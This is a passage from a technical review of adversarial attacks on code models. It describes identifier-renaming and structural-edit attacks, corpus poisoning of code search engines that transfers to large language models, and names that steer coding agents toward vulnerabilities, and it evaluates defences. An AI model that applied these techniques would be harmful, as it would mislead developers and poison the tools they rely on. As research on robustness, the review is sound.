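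*Security of Language Models for Code* describes the attack as having three parts. The Destroyer applies behaviour-preserving transformations that weaken the features the model relies on for its correct prediction. The Finder collects programs that the model assigns to the target label and identifies which of their features most influence that prediction. The Merger then inserts the strongest of these features into the program under attack.

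This avoids two problems with using gradients. The Destroyer can use transformations that have no useful derivative, and the Finder takes its features from real programs, so the attack never has to convert a blend of tokens back into code. Like the word-count baseline TFIDF, the Finder searches other programs for evidence of the target label, but it measures what influences the model instead of counting names.

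The attack targeted code2vec, GGNN and CodeBERT. According to the review, it outperformed DAMP and the authorship attack of Quiring and colleagues on undefended models. Gao and colleagues claim a significant advantage on defended models too. DAMP, as published, changes one name, while this attack first rewrites parts of the program and then adds new material. Some of its advantage over DAMP may therefore come from the larger edit, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the gradient is a poor guide.

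### Structure first, then names: Strike

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Strike, an attack that uses a language model to write the structural edits that gradients don't help with. Strike divides the program into small blocks and asks OpenChat-3.5 for ten rewrites of a block. It discards those that don't parse and keeps the five whose embeddings are most similar to the original's. It then runs the victim model on up to three edited programs at a time and continues from the best one.

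Strike first inserts dead code, then rewrites loops and conditions, and finally reorders statements. If the prediction still hasn't changed, it starts renaming identifiers. For each identifier, it prepares 30 candidate names that resemble the old name but come from programs unlike the one under attack. It tests every candidate for every identifier, keeps only the best renaming overall, and repeats with the remaining identifiers. A program with ten identifiers needs up to 300 model runs for the first renaming. When no renaming helps, Strike makes the least harmful one anyway, and it stops after two such renamings in a row.

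Duan and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, each trained for three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), finding vulnerabilities, and summarising code. They compared their attack with four other black-box attacks. CODA borrows structures and names from programs with the opposite label, while ITGen, BeamAttack and ALERT only rename identifiers. The table shows success rates as a share of the programs the model handled correctly before the attack, averaged over the three models. A dash means they didn't run the attack on that task.

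| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.5% | 98.5% | 73.5% |
| CODA | 24.6% | 93.3% | – |
| ITGen | 20.7% | – | – |
| ALERT | 17.9% | 63.1% | 48.4% |
| BeamAttack | 14.2% | – | 37.3% |

The result for vulnerability detection is less impressive than it looks because the victim models were right about only 64% of the programs, on a task with two possible answers, so many of their correct predictions were probably close to guesses. For summaries, an attack succeeds when the new summary no longer shares any sequence of four words with the reference, which can happen when the summary is reworded but still accurate. Strike failed on almost two thirds of the programs in clone detection, the most demanding test, where the victim models were about 96% accurate.

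Duan and colleagues also removed parts of Strike to see what each contributes. The rates below are averages over the three tasks.

| Victim | Full attack | Without structural edits | Without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 77.0% | 63.0% | 28.9% |
| CodeGPT | 65.9% | 53.2% | 29.3% |
| CodeT5 | 64.7% | 48.4% | 37.5% |

Structural edits add 13 to 16 percentage points to Strike's success rate, while renaming adds 27 to 48. Names are therefore still the main weakness of these models, even against an attack whose main novelty is its structural edits. With renaming alone, Strike's success rate averages 55% over all victims and tasks, compared with about 43% for ALERT, which also only renames. So part of Strike's lead comes from a more effective or longer search for names.

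Each attack ran with its own default settings, so the number of model runs differed. Against CodeBERT, Strike needed an average of 906 runs per program for clone detection, 1,505 for vulnerability detection and 155 for summaries, plus about four or five requests to the language model. ITGen and CODA used fewer runs than Strike on clone detection, ALERT used the fewest on vulnerability detection, and Strike used the fewest on summaries. A cap on model runs could therefore change the size of Strike's lead on the first two tasks.

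Duan and colleagues extended the comparison with CODA to two newer models. On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Strike succeeded on 99.96% of the programs with 806 runs, and CODA on 96.2% with 1,549. The model's accuracy was again only about 62%. None of the attacks compared with Strike uses gradients, so the experiments don't show how Strike would compare with a white-box attack.

### What the comparisons hold constant

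A fair comparison of two searches would give them the same victim, the same permitted edits and the same number of model runs. The experiments with STRATA, MHM and Strike each leave at least one of these unequal. The ranking of attacks can also depend on the measure. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) reports that its attack, RNNS, had a higher success rate than MHM and ALERT on all 18 victims but needed the fewest model runs on only 8.

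The comparison between DAMP and random names is still the cleanest test of the gradient itself, because it kept all three equal. DAMP's clear lead shows that the gradient carries information about which names will work. But following the gradient may not be the best way to find them, since TFIDF beat DAMP on several labels under the same conditions.

An attack's success can depend as much on the model attacked as on the search. Random edits changed two thirds of code2vec's predictions but none of those made by Srikant and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence models. If both figures are right, almost any search will look effective on code2vec, and a success rate there is little evidence of how well the same attack would work on another model. Researchers reported in February 2026 that edits chosen with a gradient worked far better than random ones against detectors built on large language models.

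## How small the edit is and whether behaviour is preserved

An attack on an image can keep the change to each pixel too small to see, but Yefet and colleagues point out that every change to a program is perceptible, so the distance measures for images don't carry over. They allow only a single edit instead. Other researchers count renamed variables, changed tokens or edited characters, or judge whether the new names still make sense. Which of two edits is smaller can depend on the measure.

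### Measuring the same edits in different ways

The sorting method that DAMP attacked has five variables, including its parameter. The parameter `array` occurs nine times, the loop counter `i` occurs four times, and `temp`, which holds a value while two elements are swapped, occurs twice.

The table compares four edits to this method. "Characters edited" is the smallest number of letters to insert, delete or replace, added up over all occurrences.

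| Measure | `array` → `ttypes` | `array` → `inputs` | `temp` → `tmp` and `i` → `k` | Add `int upperhexdigits;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sites edited | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Existing tokens changed | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Statements added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Characters edited | 54 | 54 | 6 | 18 |
| Average change in name length | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – |

Renaming `array` is a smaller edit than the pair of renamings if we count variables or sites, but larger if we count tokens or characters. It changes nine tokens, one for each occurrence of the variable. Adding the unused declaration changes no existing tokens, but it is the only edit that adds a statement, and a reader may wonder what the statement is for.

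The first two columns are identical, although `inputs` is a sensible name for the array and `ttypes` isn't. Telling the two names apart requires some measure of meaning. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five black-box attacks using the shares of identifiers and tokens changed, the character edits, and a similarity score. The score is the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's embeddings of the program before and after the attack, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way.

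This score is hard to interpret. It averaged 0.9701 for attacks on CodeGPT and 0.9716 for attacks on CodeBERT. The difference is statistically significant, but we can learn little from it about what a reader would notice. The score also relies on CodeBERT, one of the attacked models, which these same renamings can mislead.

*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared such measures with six programmers' ratings of how natural the renamed code looked. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that programs with smaller edits always got higher ratings, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.19 for the share of identifiers renamed, −0.31 for the share of tokens changed and −0.47 for character edits. For the similarity score, where higher means more similar, it was 0.46. The number of renamed variables, a common limit on attacks, is therefore a poor guide to whether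 the result looks natural.

### ALERT: names a developer might choose

In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) object that earlier attacks preserve what the code does but not what it means to a human reader. Their example is the C function `buffer_empty`, which checks whether a buffer's offset is zero. MHM, the random-sampling attack, misled the model by renaming the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The function works as before, but a reviewer would probably question the name. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which the Eclipse and Mozilla projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or breaches of coding conventions.

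Their own attack, ALERT, renamed `buffer` to `queue`, which also changed the prediction. ALERT gets candidate names from CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, the pre-trained models that its victim models are built on. These models split an unfamiliar name into known pieces, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. They were partly trained to predict hidden tokens from the surrounding code, so ALERT uses them to find replacements for each piece. It joins the replacements into new names, embeds each name in its context, and ranks the names by their cosine similarity to the original.

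For every occurrence of a variable, ALERT predicts 60 candidate names, which tend to fit the surrounding code. It keeps the 30 most similar to the old name, which tend to be close to it in meaning. It then merges the lists for all occurrences and removes keywords and invalid names.

ALERT is a black-box attack, so it can't use a gradient to decide which variable to rename first. It replaces each occurrence of a variable, one at a time, with a token for "unknown" and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. The variable's importance is the sum of these drops. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.85 at one occurrence and to 0.90 at the other, the importance is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Yang and colleagues compare this score to the gradient in a white-box attack.

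The attack starts with the most important variable, tests all its candidate names, and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. It then moves to the next variable. If this greedy search fails, a genetic algorithm tries combinations of renamings that the greedy search may have missed.

The table shows non-targeted success rates among programs that the model classified correctly and that had at least one local variable. MHM used ALERT's candidate names in this test, so both attacks chose from the same names but searched differently.

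| Task | CodeBERT: MHM | CodeBERT: ALERT | GraphCodeBERT: MHM | GraphCodeBERT: ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection (C) | 35.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Clone detection (Java) | 20.1% | 27.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Author identification (Python) | 19.3% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 61.5% |

ALERT did better on all six victim models and needed about half as many model runs. Its success rates were highest on vulnerability detection, but the victim models there were only 64% accurate before the attack. When Du and colleagues used ALERT on a CodeBERT model that was 98.7% accurate on a different vulnerability dataset, the attack succeeded on only 4.2% of the programs. The author-identification test had 132 files, so one file changes the success rate by almost a percentage point.

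### Do people find the names natural?

Yang and colleagues also ran a user study with four programmers who had not worked on the paper. Each rated edits to 100 C functions of at most 200 tokens, all of which ALERT and both versions of MHM had attacked successfully. The raters saw the original next to the edited function, with the changed names highlighted, but didn't know which attack had produced the edit. They rated their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" on a scale from 1 to 5.

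ALERT's names scored 3.95 on average for naturalness. MHM scored much lower with its own random names, though the paper gives that score as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results. When MHM used ALERT's candidate names, it scored only slightly below ALERT, so the naturalness comes from the candidate names rather than the search.

The highlighting told the raters where to look, so the study can't show whether a reviewer would notice the change unprompted. The statement also combines two questions, whether a name looks natural and whether it describes the variable accurately. For example, `queue` may look natural in C code but misdescribe a buffer.

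Mu and colleagues found the names much less natural. They had GPT-4 rate adversarial examples from 1 to 5 on how well the names suited their roles and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen them. ALERT averaged 1.94 and MHM 1.16. ALERT also ranked above MHM in the user study, but GPT-4 rated its names as unnatural.

Several differences could explain the gap. The programs came from other tasks and were not limited to 200 tokens, so one score often had to cover more renamed variables. The prompt also told GPT-4 that the second program was adversarial, which may have lowered its ratings. The six human raters matched GPT-4's score exactly on 86% of MHM's examples but only 49% of ALERT's, although they were within one point on 90% of ALERT's. GPT-4's ratings are therefore least precise for ALERT, the attack in dispute, but the human raters also tended to score ALERT's names low.

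Unaltered code doesn't always score well either. Mu and colleagues trained a smaller model to rate programs without seeing an original, and ran it on 1,000 unaltered programs per task. It gave a score of 2 or less to 4% to 9% of them, depending on the task, and gave the top score to fewer than 40%.

### RNNS: limits on length and similarity

RNNS, the attack from *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, takes its replacement names from real variables in public code. It allows a replacement only if the old and new names differ in length by at most three characters and their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85. An attacker could also filter by naming style, such as camel case.

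To choose the order of variables, RNNS tries 16 fixed names for each and starts with the variable whose name affects the model's probabilities most. It then estimates a promising direction from the names that have worked best so far:

```
Δ     ←  0.8 · Δ + 0.2 · (E(current) − E(previous))
seed  =  E(current) + Δ
```

Here E is the embedding of a name, and "current" and "previous" are the latest two names that lowered the model's confidence in the correct label. Suppose Δ is zero and the best name's embedding has moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The new Δ is (0, 0.2) and the seed is (1, 1.2), slightly further in the same direction. RNNS tests the 60 permitted names closest to the seed and repeats this up to six times per variable. It uses the model's outputs as a rough substitute for the gradient.

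The paper measures the size of successful attacks by the number of variables renamed and the change in name length. In the table below, the first column gives the range of averages across three victim models, and the second gives the range of averages across 18 combinations of model and task.

| Attack | Variables renamed | Change in name length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| RNNS | 3.5–3.7 | 2.0–2.5 |
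| MHM | 5.2–5.6 | 3.4–6.8 |
| ALERT | 5.7–6.3 | 0.6–1.5 in 15 cases, 4.1–4.7 in three |

RNNS renames the fewest variables on average, but ALERT changes name length less in 15 of the 18 cases. The paper nevertheless concludes that RNNS's changes are no larger than its rivals' on either measure. The averages also cover different programs, because each attack succeeded on a different set.

A limit of three characters restricts long names much more than short ones. In attacks on a CodeBERT model that classifies C programming exercises, RNNS stayed within this limit but still more than doubled the average length of the variables it renamed, from 1.58 to 3.44 characters.

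### What tighter limits cost the attacker

Every restriction removes candidates, some of which would have changed the prediction. RNNS measures this most directly, because its developers ran the same search with and without the two limits. Removing the limits raised the success rate on all 18 victims, by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 18.4 points, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 8.35%. The unrestricted search also needed fewer model runs in 14 cases.

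The largest gains were mostly in author identification, where the success rate against CodeBERT rose from 73.4% to 91.7%. Naming habits are part of a programmer's style, so a model that identifies authors may depend heavily on names. A filter that keeps new names close to the old ones may preserve some of that style.

Comparing results from two papers gives an estimate of how much requiring natural names weakens an attack. The RNNS paper reports results for MHM with its ordinary names, and the ALERT paper reports results for MHM with ALERT's natural candidates. Both papers used the same datasets, and their victim models for vulnerability detection and clone detection had identical accuracies.

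| Victim | MHM, ordinary names | MHM, ALERT's names | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 50.5% | 35.7% | 14.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 75.2% | 55.2% | 20.0 |
| CodeBERT, clones | 39.7% | 20.1% | 19.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 9.6% | 3.4% | 6.2 |

Using natural names appears to lower MHM's success rate by 6 to 20 percentage points. Two research groups ran these experiments, so differences in their settings may explain some of the drop. But their results for ALERT on the same four victim models differ by less than 3 points, which suggests that most of the drop comes from the names.

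Du and colleagues found the same trade-off across attacks. MHM succeeded on 57.8% of programs on average and ALERT on 20.3%, even though ALERT used more model runs (1,946 against 1,614). Du and colleagues suggest that unnatural names may work partly because they make the program unlike anything in the model's training data. If so, requiring natural names removes this advantage as well as many candidates.

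A smaller edit budget has a similar cost, as Srikant and colleagues' results for one site and for five showed.

### When a renaming changes what the program does

All these figures assume that the edited program still behaves as before. For a renaming, the attacker must change every occurrence of the variable and leave the same word alone where it means something else, such as a field or part of a string. The new name must not clash with another variable in the same scope. It must also not capture a use of something else, as happens in this Java class:

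```
class Account {
    int total = 100;
    int add(int amount) { return total + amount; }
}
```

If an attacker renames the parameter `amount` to `total`, the method becomes

```
    int add(int total) { return total + total; }
```

Both uses of `total` now refer to the parameter, which hides the field. The call `add(5)` now returns 10 instead of 105, although the attacker renamed the parameter consistently and the class still compiles.

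Other code may also depend on a name. In Python, a caller can write `area(width=3)`, which fails if someone renames the parameter `width` without updating the call. Reflection lets a program look up a field by name while running. Some libraries save objects to files under their field names, so renaming a field can make old files unreadable. An attack that analyses only one function can't detect these uses. Renaming only local variables mostly avoids these problems, but Srikant and colleagues' attack also renames parameters and fields.

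Evidence that an edit preserves behaviour comes in four strengths:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Would it accept the faulty `add`? |
|---|---|---|
| The program parses | The text follows the language's grammar | Yes |
| It compiles | The compiler can resolve its names and types | Yes |
| It passes tests | Its results are right for the tested inputs | Only if the tests miss the error |
| A proof of equivalence | It behaves the same for all inputs | No |

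A test that calls only `add(100)` would miss the error, because both versions return 200.

Proving equivalence is impossible for some pairs of programs, but renaming is an easy case. If every name refers to the same declaration as before and nothing outside the edited code or at run time depends on the names, the two programs are equivalent. The attacks use rules to enforce parts of this condition. Yefet and colleagues checked that a new name didn't match an existing variable. They state that the edited code still compiles, but they don't report running a compiler.

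Yang and colleagues set stricter rules for their attack, ALERT. It renames only local variables that the code itself defines and initialises, skips any that share a name with a field, and uses only new names that don't occur anywhere in the code. These rules would prevent the error in `add`, but they can't prevent a clash with a C macro from another file, because the attack doesn't read that file. The ALERT paper doesn't report compiling or testing the edited code. The RNNS paper defines an attack as leaving behaviour unchanged, but it doesn't report checking this either.

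Such rules aren't enough to ensure that structural edits preserve behaviour. Neither is Strike's check that a rewrite parses, since a rewritten loop can parse and still stop one iteration too early.

Researchers could have checked some of the data more strongly by running the programs before and after the attack and comparing their output. This would work for many of the programs in ALERT's author-identification data, which are competition entries, and in three of the six RNNS datasets, which consist of solutions to programming exercises. It would be harder for the functions in ALERT's vulnerability test, which come from two large C projects and are hard to compile without the rest of the code.

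## Matching code to an attacker's search query: a 2026 attack that transfers between models

A code search engine takes a request in plain English, such as "fastest way to load data", and lists the functions that fit it best. Since the engine assigns no label for an attacker to change, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, attack the ranking. They rename the identifiers in an irrelevant function until the engine ranks that function above the right answer. They choose the new names using a small public model, and these also mislead much larger models.

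### Ranking instead of classification

Code search engines use an embedding model to turn each function into a single vector in advance, because running a large language model on millions of functions for every query would take too much computation. When a query arrives, the model turns it into a vector too, and the engine sorts the functions by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Programmers use these engines directly, and coding assistants use them to fetch examples before writing code.

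The attacker picks a query and an irrelevant function, then looks for the renaming that makes the function most similar to the query. The query replaces the target label used in attacks on classifiers, and the similarity replaces the loss. Because code search ranks functions, success also depends on how the competing functions score. If a renaming raises a function's similarity from 0.20 to 0.55, the function overtakes a correct answer that scores 0.50 but stays behind one that scores 0.60.

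The attacker also has to get the function into the collection that the engine searches, for example by publishing a repository or slipping a change into an existing one. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, although it doesn't change the model or its training data.

One published example is a C function that reverses an array of bytes. The attacker's query describes a different function, which copies the content of one string reference to an output reference by direct assignment. The attack renames `s` to `reference`, `len` to `content`, `ix` to `assignment` and `t` to `output`, all words from the query. The similarity between the code and the query rises from 0.39 to 0.65 on CodeT5+, the model that supplied the gradients. On Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times as large, it rises from 0.10 to 0.51.

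### Scoring the pieces of a name

These models split names into tokens, and the attack replaces the tokens one by one. Suppose a token t occurs at n places as part of the same identifier, and G₁ to Gₙ are the gradients of the similarity at those places. The score for replacing t by t' is

```
(e_t' − e_t) · (G₁ + … + Gₙ)  +  0.1 · max over query tokens q of (e_q · e_t')
```

The first part is the first-order score that DAMP uses, except that the attacker wants the highest value. The second part is a bonus for tokens whose embeddings resemble the embedding of a word in the query. Wang and colleagues added it because search models tend to favour code that shares words with the query.

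Suppose the gradient predicts a rise of 0.40 for `hdu` and 0.30 for `load`, and their highest dot products with a query token are 0.5 and 2. These dot products add bonuses of 0.05 and 0.20, which bring the total scores to 0.45 and 0.50, so the attack chooses `load` instead of `hdu`.

Two rules restrict the replacements. To preserve the naming style, a new token must have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one, and underscores that stand alone stay in place. Different identifiers must also receive different names, which becomes a problem when two of them score best with the same token:

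| Old token | `data` | `table` | `load` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tab` | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| `s` | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If `tab` gets its best match, `data`, the best remaining choice for `s` is `load`, and the total is 1.1. Assigning `table` to `tab` and `data` to `s` instead raises the total to 1.5. The attack finds the best assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems.

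The attack then recomputes the gradient for the renamed function and repeats the process, for five rounds in all. It keeps the version with the highest similarity, which is the original if no renaming helped. On CodeT5+, this takes about three seconds per function.

### Why separate choices are only an approximation

Choosing each token separately is correct only under the linear approximation, where the predicted effects add up. In the real model, putting `load` into a second name may have little effect if the first name already contains it.

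Recomputing the gradient each round corrects part of this error. But if the attacker always keeps the latest version, the average similarity levels off and fluctuates after three rounds, so some rounds must make the result worse. Keeping the best version so far avoids this loss, but going from five rounds to ten then raises the similarity by less than 0.02.

The attack has no edit budget and can rename every identifier the function defines. Wang and colleagues check that behaviour is unchanged by parsing the result and requiring the syntax tree to keep its structure, but they don't report running the edited code. Renaming a function breaks any code that calls it by the old name, though this matters little if the attacker publishes the function as new code.

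### What happens to the search results

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 20,000 query-function pairs. Half came from CosQA, which matches web queries with Python functions. The other half came from *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark of C and C++ functions that the same group collected from GitHub. The team prepared the attacks using two surrogate models, CodeT5+ with 110 million parameters and OASIS with 1.5 billion. With each surrogate and dataset, the attack increased the surrogate's similarity score for at least 97.4% of the pairs.

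This figure includes even small rises. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is a better measure of the damage. It is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the position of the correct function, so first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1. For each query, the attack used CodeT5+ as the surrogate and renamed identifiers in 10% of the irrelevant functions (about 50), all aimed at that query.

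In the table, "gap" is the average similarity of correct functions minus that of irrelevant ones before the attack, and "rise" is the average increase the attack produced. All values are multiplied by 100.

| Data | Model | Gap | Rise | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosQA | CodeT5+ | 33.6 | 38.9 | 74.1 | 1.8 |
| CosQA | OASIS | 21.4 | 18.2 | 80.6 | 6.0 |
| CosQA | Nomic-embed-code | 39.8 | 39.3 | 83.0 | 6.0 |
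| CosQA | Voyage-code-3 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 87.1 | 9.5 |
| CLARC | CodeT5+ | 27.1 | 26.6 | 58.8 | 2.2 |
| CLARC | OASIS | 31.2 | 13.1 | 86.5 | 66.0 |
| CLARC | Nomic-embed-code | 48.3 | 24.7 | 86.2 | 56.0 |
| CLARC | Voyage-code-3 | 33.9 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 61.3 |

The abstract reports that MRR fell by "up to 77%". This is the absolute fall in percentage points, from 87.1 to 9.5 on Voyage-code-3. The relative fall is 89% on that model and 98% on CodeT5+. MRR would be about 9.5 if the correct function ranked tenth or eleventh for every query.

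The gap explains why the attack does much less damage on CLARC. On CosQA, the rise closes at least 80% of the gap on every model, and with 50 attempts per query, a few functions are likely to outrank the correct one. On CLARC, the rise closes 41% to 51% of the gap on the three models that weren't the surrogate, so the correct function often keeps its rank.

Even with five functions aimed at each query, rather than a generous fifty, the MRR on CosQA fell by 44 to 54 points, although the correct function nearly always stayed in the top ten.

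A harder test used one shared collection of 20 queries and 500 functions, with one attacked function per query. The MRR fell by 38.2 points on CodeT5+, 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code and 11.9 on OASIS. With 20 queries, each correct function that drops from first place to second lowers the MRR by 2.5 points, so the fall on OASIS equals about five such drops. The falls shrank to between 4 and 6 points when each attacked function had to serve four queries.

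### Transfer to larger models

Names prepared on CodeT5+ raised the similarity on the other three embedding models for at least 98% of the pairs. Names prepared on OASIS did so for 93.6% to 98.1% of them, despite the claim in the paper's text that every combination exceeded 95%. The attack also worked on Java, JavaScript and Go.

On OASIS, the names from CodeT5+ raised the similarity on CosQA by 18.2 points, compared with 13.7 for the names that the attack found with OASIS's own gradients. An attacker with full access to the victim may therefore do better with a different model, perhaps because the gradient is less reliable for choosing names on OASIS.

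Wang and colleagues also measured whether a large rise on the surrogate predicts a large rise on other models. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.64 for attacks prepared on CodeT5+, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for those prepared on OASIS. An attacker can therefore use the surrogate to estimate which functions will mislead a closed model. OASIS may predict the results on Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 better because all three split text into almost the same tokens. Part of the correlation could also come from the functions, since one with many names to change allows more edits whichever model is attacked.

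The last test used two general language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each had to pick the function that matched a detailed description from a set of functions. The attack changed two of the wrong functions, again with CodeT5+ as the surrogate. Average accuracy over five programming languages fell from 94.6% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.0% to 78.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The paper lists 200 queries in three languages for this dataset but gives results for five, so it is unclear how many queries each percentage represents. It reports no correlations for the language models.

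### What each part of the attack contributes

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with one part of the attack removed at a time. The table shows the average rise in similarity on CosQA, multiplied by 100, and the accuracy of the language models, averaged over the five languages.

| Version | Rise, CodeT5+ | Rise, Nomic-embed-code | Accuracy, GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy, Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
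| Full attack | 38.9 | 39.3 | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| No gradient | 30.9 | 35.4 | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| No bonus for query words | 30.9 | 22.7 | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| No style rule | 39.5 | 40.0 | 90.4% | 91.4% |

On CodeT5+, removing either the gradient or the bonus lowers the rise by about 8 points. On Nomic-embed-code, removing the gradient lowers it by only 4 points, while removing the bonus lowers it by almost 17. An attacker who puts the query's words into the names without computing any gradient achieves 90% of the full effect on that model.

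The weight of the bonus has a similar effect. In a test on 1,000 pairs, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 added 5.9 points on CodeT5+ and 13.6 on Nomic-embed-code. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 partly because it worked best on the models they then used to test transfer. An attacker without access to the victim model couldn't choose the weight this way, but any weight from 0.05 to 0.5 gives similar results.

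The gradient and the bonus often rank the same tokens highly. In 83% of cases, the token that the full attack chose was among the 20 ranked highest by the gradient alone. This is plausible, since a gradient that points towards the query should rank words related to the query highly.

Removing the style rule makes almost no difference to the embedding models, but the language models then recover most of their accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that incoherent names are less likely to mislead a language model. If so, natural-looking names help this attack, whereas they weakened the ALERT and MHM attacks on classifiers.

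### Why these edits transfer when DAMP's did not

Yefet and colleagues had found no significant evidence of transfer between models, for example from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, and left the question open. The search attack makes more edits than DAMP, targets a different task and chooses names that resemble the query. Wang and colleagues say the cause of the transfer is unclear. They suggest overlapping training data as one possibility, but few of the models' developers have published enough details to check this.

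Attacks had transferred between models of code before 2026. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) took adversarial examples made on one of five comment-writing models and tested them on the other four. Its attack transferred better than one based on the same sampling method as MHM.

The number of edits is unlikely to be the main reason, because a few edits can transfer even without any ranking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, ran Srikant and colleagues' attack, which edited at most five sites, against a small model with 48 million parameters. It changed 44.8% of that model's correct predictions of function names. The same edited programs changed 29.5% of GPT-3.5's correct predictions and 21.0% of GPT-4's.

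That attack was non-targeted, which probably helped it transfer. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), non-targeted attacks on image classifiers transfer much better than targeted ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test random edits on the large models, so some of the predictions might have changed even without gradient guidance.

Conversely, an attack can make many edits and still transfer poorly, even in a ranking task. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) attacked search engines for ordinary text with 50-token passages in which any token could be replaced. The passages worked on several of the models that had supplied the gradients, but poorly on other models. The test was also stricter than the one for code search, since a passage had to rank in the top 20 among 2.7 or 8.8 million passages. The code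 search test counted any rise in similarity as a success, which may explain some of the difference in results.

The change of task still seems to matter, because DAMP transfers when the goal is to match a query. Wang and colleagues adapted it to code search and prepared its edits on OASIS, where they raised the similarity by 10.5 points. The same edits raised it by 10.8 points on CodeT5+, 12.7 on Voyage-code-3 and 16.2 on Nomic-embed-code. DAMP's scoring rule has no bonus for query words. All four models are trained to place a query near the code that answers it, so an edit that moves code closer to the query in one model may well do the same in the others. These models are also newer and larger than the graph networks of 2020, so the task isn't the only thing that changed.

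The 2026 attack transfers much more strongly than the adapted DAMP, and the best explanation is that the models all rely on words, since the bonus for query words contributes most on models other than the surrogate. This also fits DAMP's failure in 2020, when it attacked graph networks with meaningless strings such as `scsqbhj`, which probably exploited quirks of one network. Any model trained on code and English processes a name like `load` in much the same way. Similarly, the adversarial passages in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) transferred very well to search engines that match words directly, mainly because they contained important words from the query.

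Wang and colleagues argue that their attack targets the meaning of the query instead of its exact words. They had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase each query, then measured the paraphrase's similarity to the same attacked code. On CosQA, the rise in similarity on Nomic-embed-code shrank only from 39.3 to 35.0 points. However, about 59% of the tokens in the paraphrases also occurred in the original queries, so shared words could explain much of this result. On CLARC, the rise on the same model shrank from 24.7 to 17.4 points.

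The models can find simple functions without informative names. In the CLARC benchmark, Wang and colleagues replaced all identifiers with placeholders such as `var_b`. For functions that use only standard types, this lowered the MRR of OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 by 2 to 3 points, whereas the attack on the same functions lowered it by 21 to 30. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the placeholders affected both correct and incorrect functions, while the attack promoted only incorrect ones. For functions with custom types, the placeholders alone lowered MRR by 15 to 24 points.

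Misleading names can also affect language models more than uninformative ones. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), giving identifiers random names changed each of a GPT model's scores for recognising algorithms by at most 5 points, though Mixtral and Llama depended more on names. *NameTrap* (2026) used names chosen to steer six coding agents towards security vulnerabilities. These names succeeded in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

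## Defences and what they cost

Most of the attacks described so far work through names, so the most direct defence is to hide names from the model. Yefet and colleagues tried this on code2vec, along with a filter for suspicious names and several ways of retraining the model. They ran their own attack, DAMP, against each version and measured how well each one named methods when not under attack.

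### Eight defences for code2vec

The table gives each version's F1 score without an attack, followed by its robustness, the percentage of methods for which DAMP failed.

| Defence | F1 without attack | Renaming, any wrong label | Renaming, target `run` | Dead code, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00% | 51.52% | 22.83% |
| Hide names at prediction only | 79.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
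| Hide names in training too | 90.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.49% | 96.73% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 94.48% | 99.33% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59% | 68.94% | 31.07% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 | 92.66 | 6.56% | 45.78% | 31.13% |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 | 98.00 | 3.18% | 40.48% | 20.01% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 | 98.99 | 2.61% | 32.48% | 19.64% |

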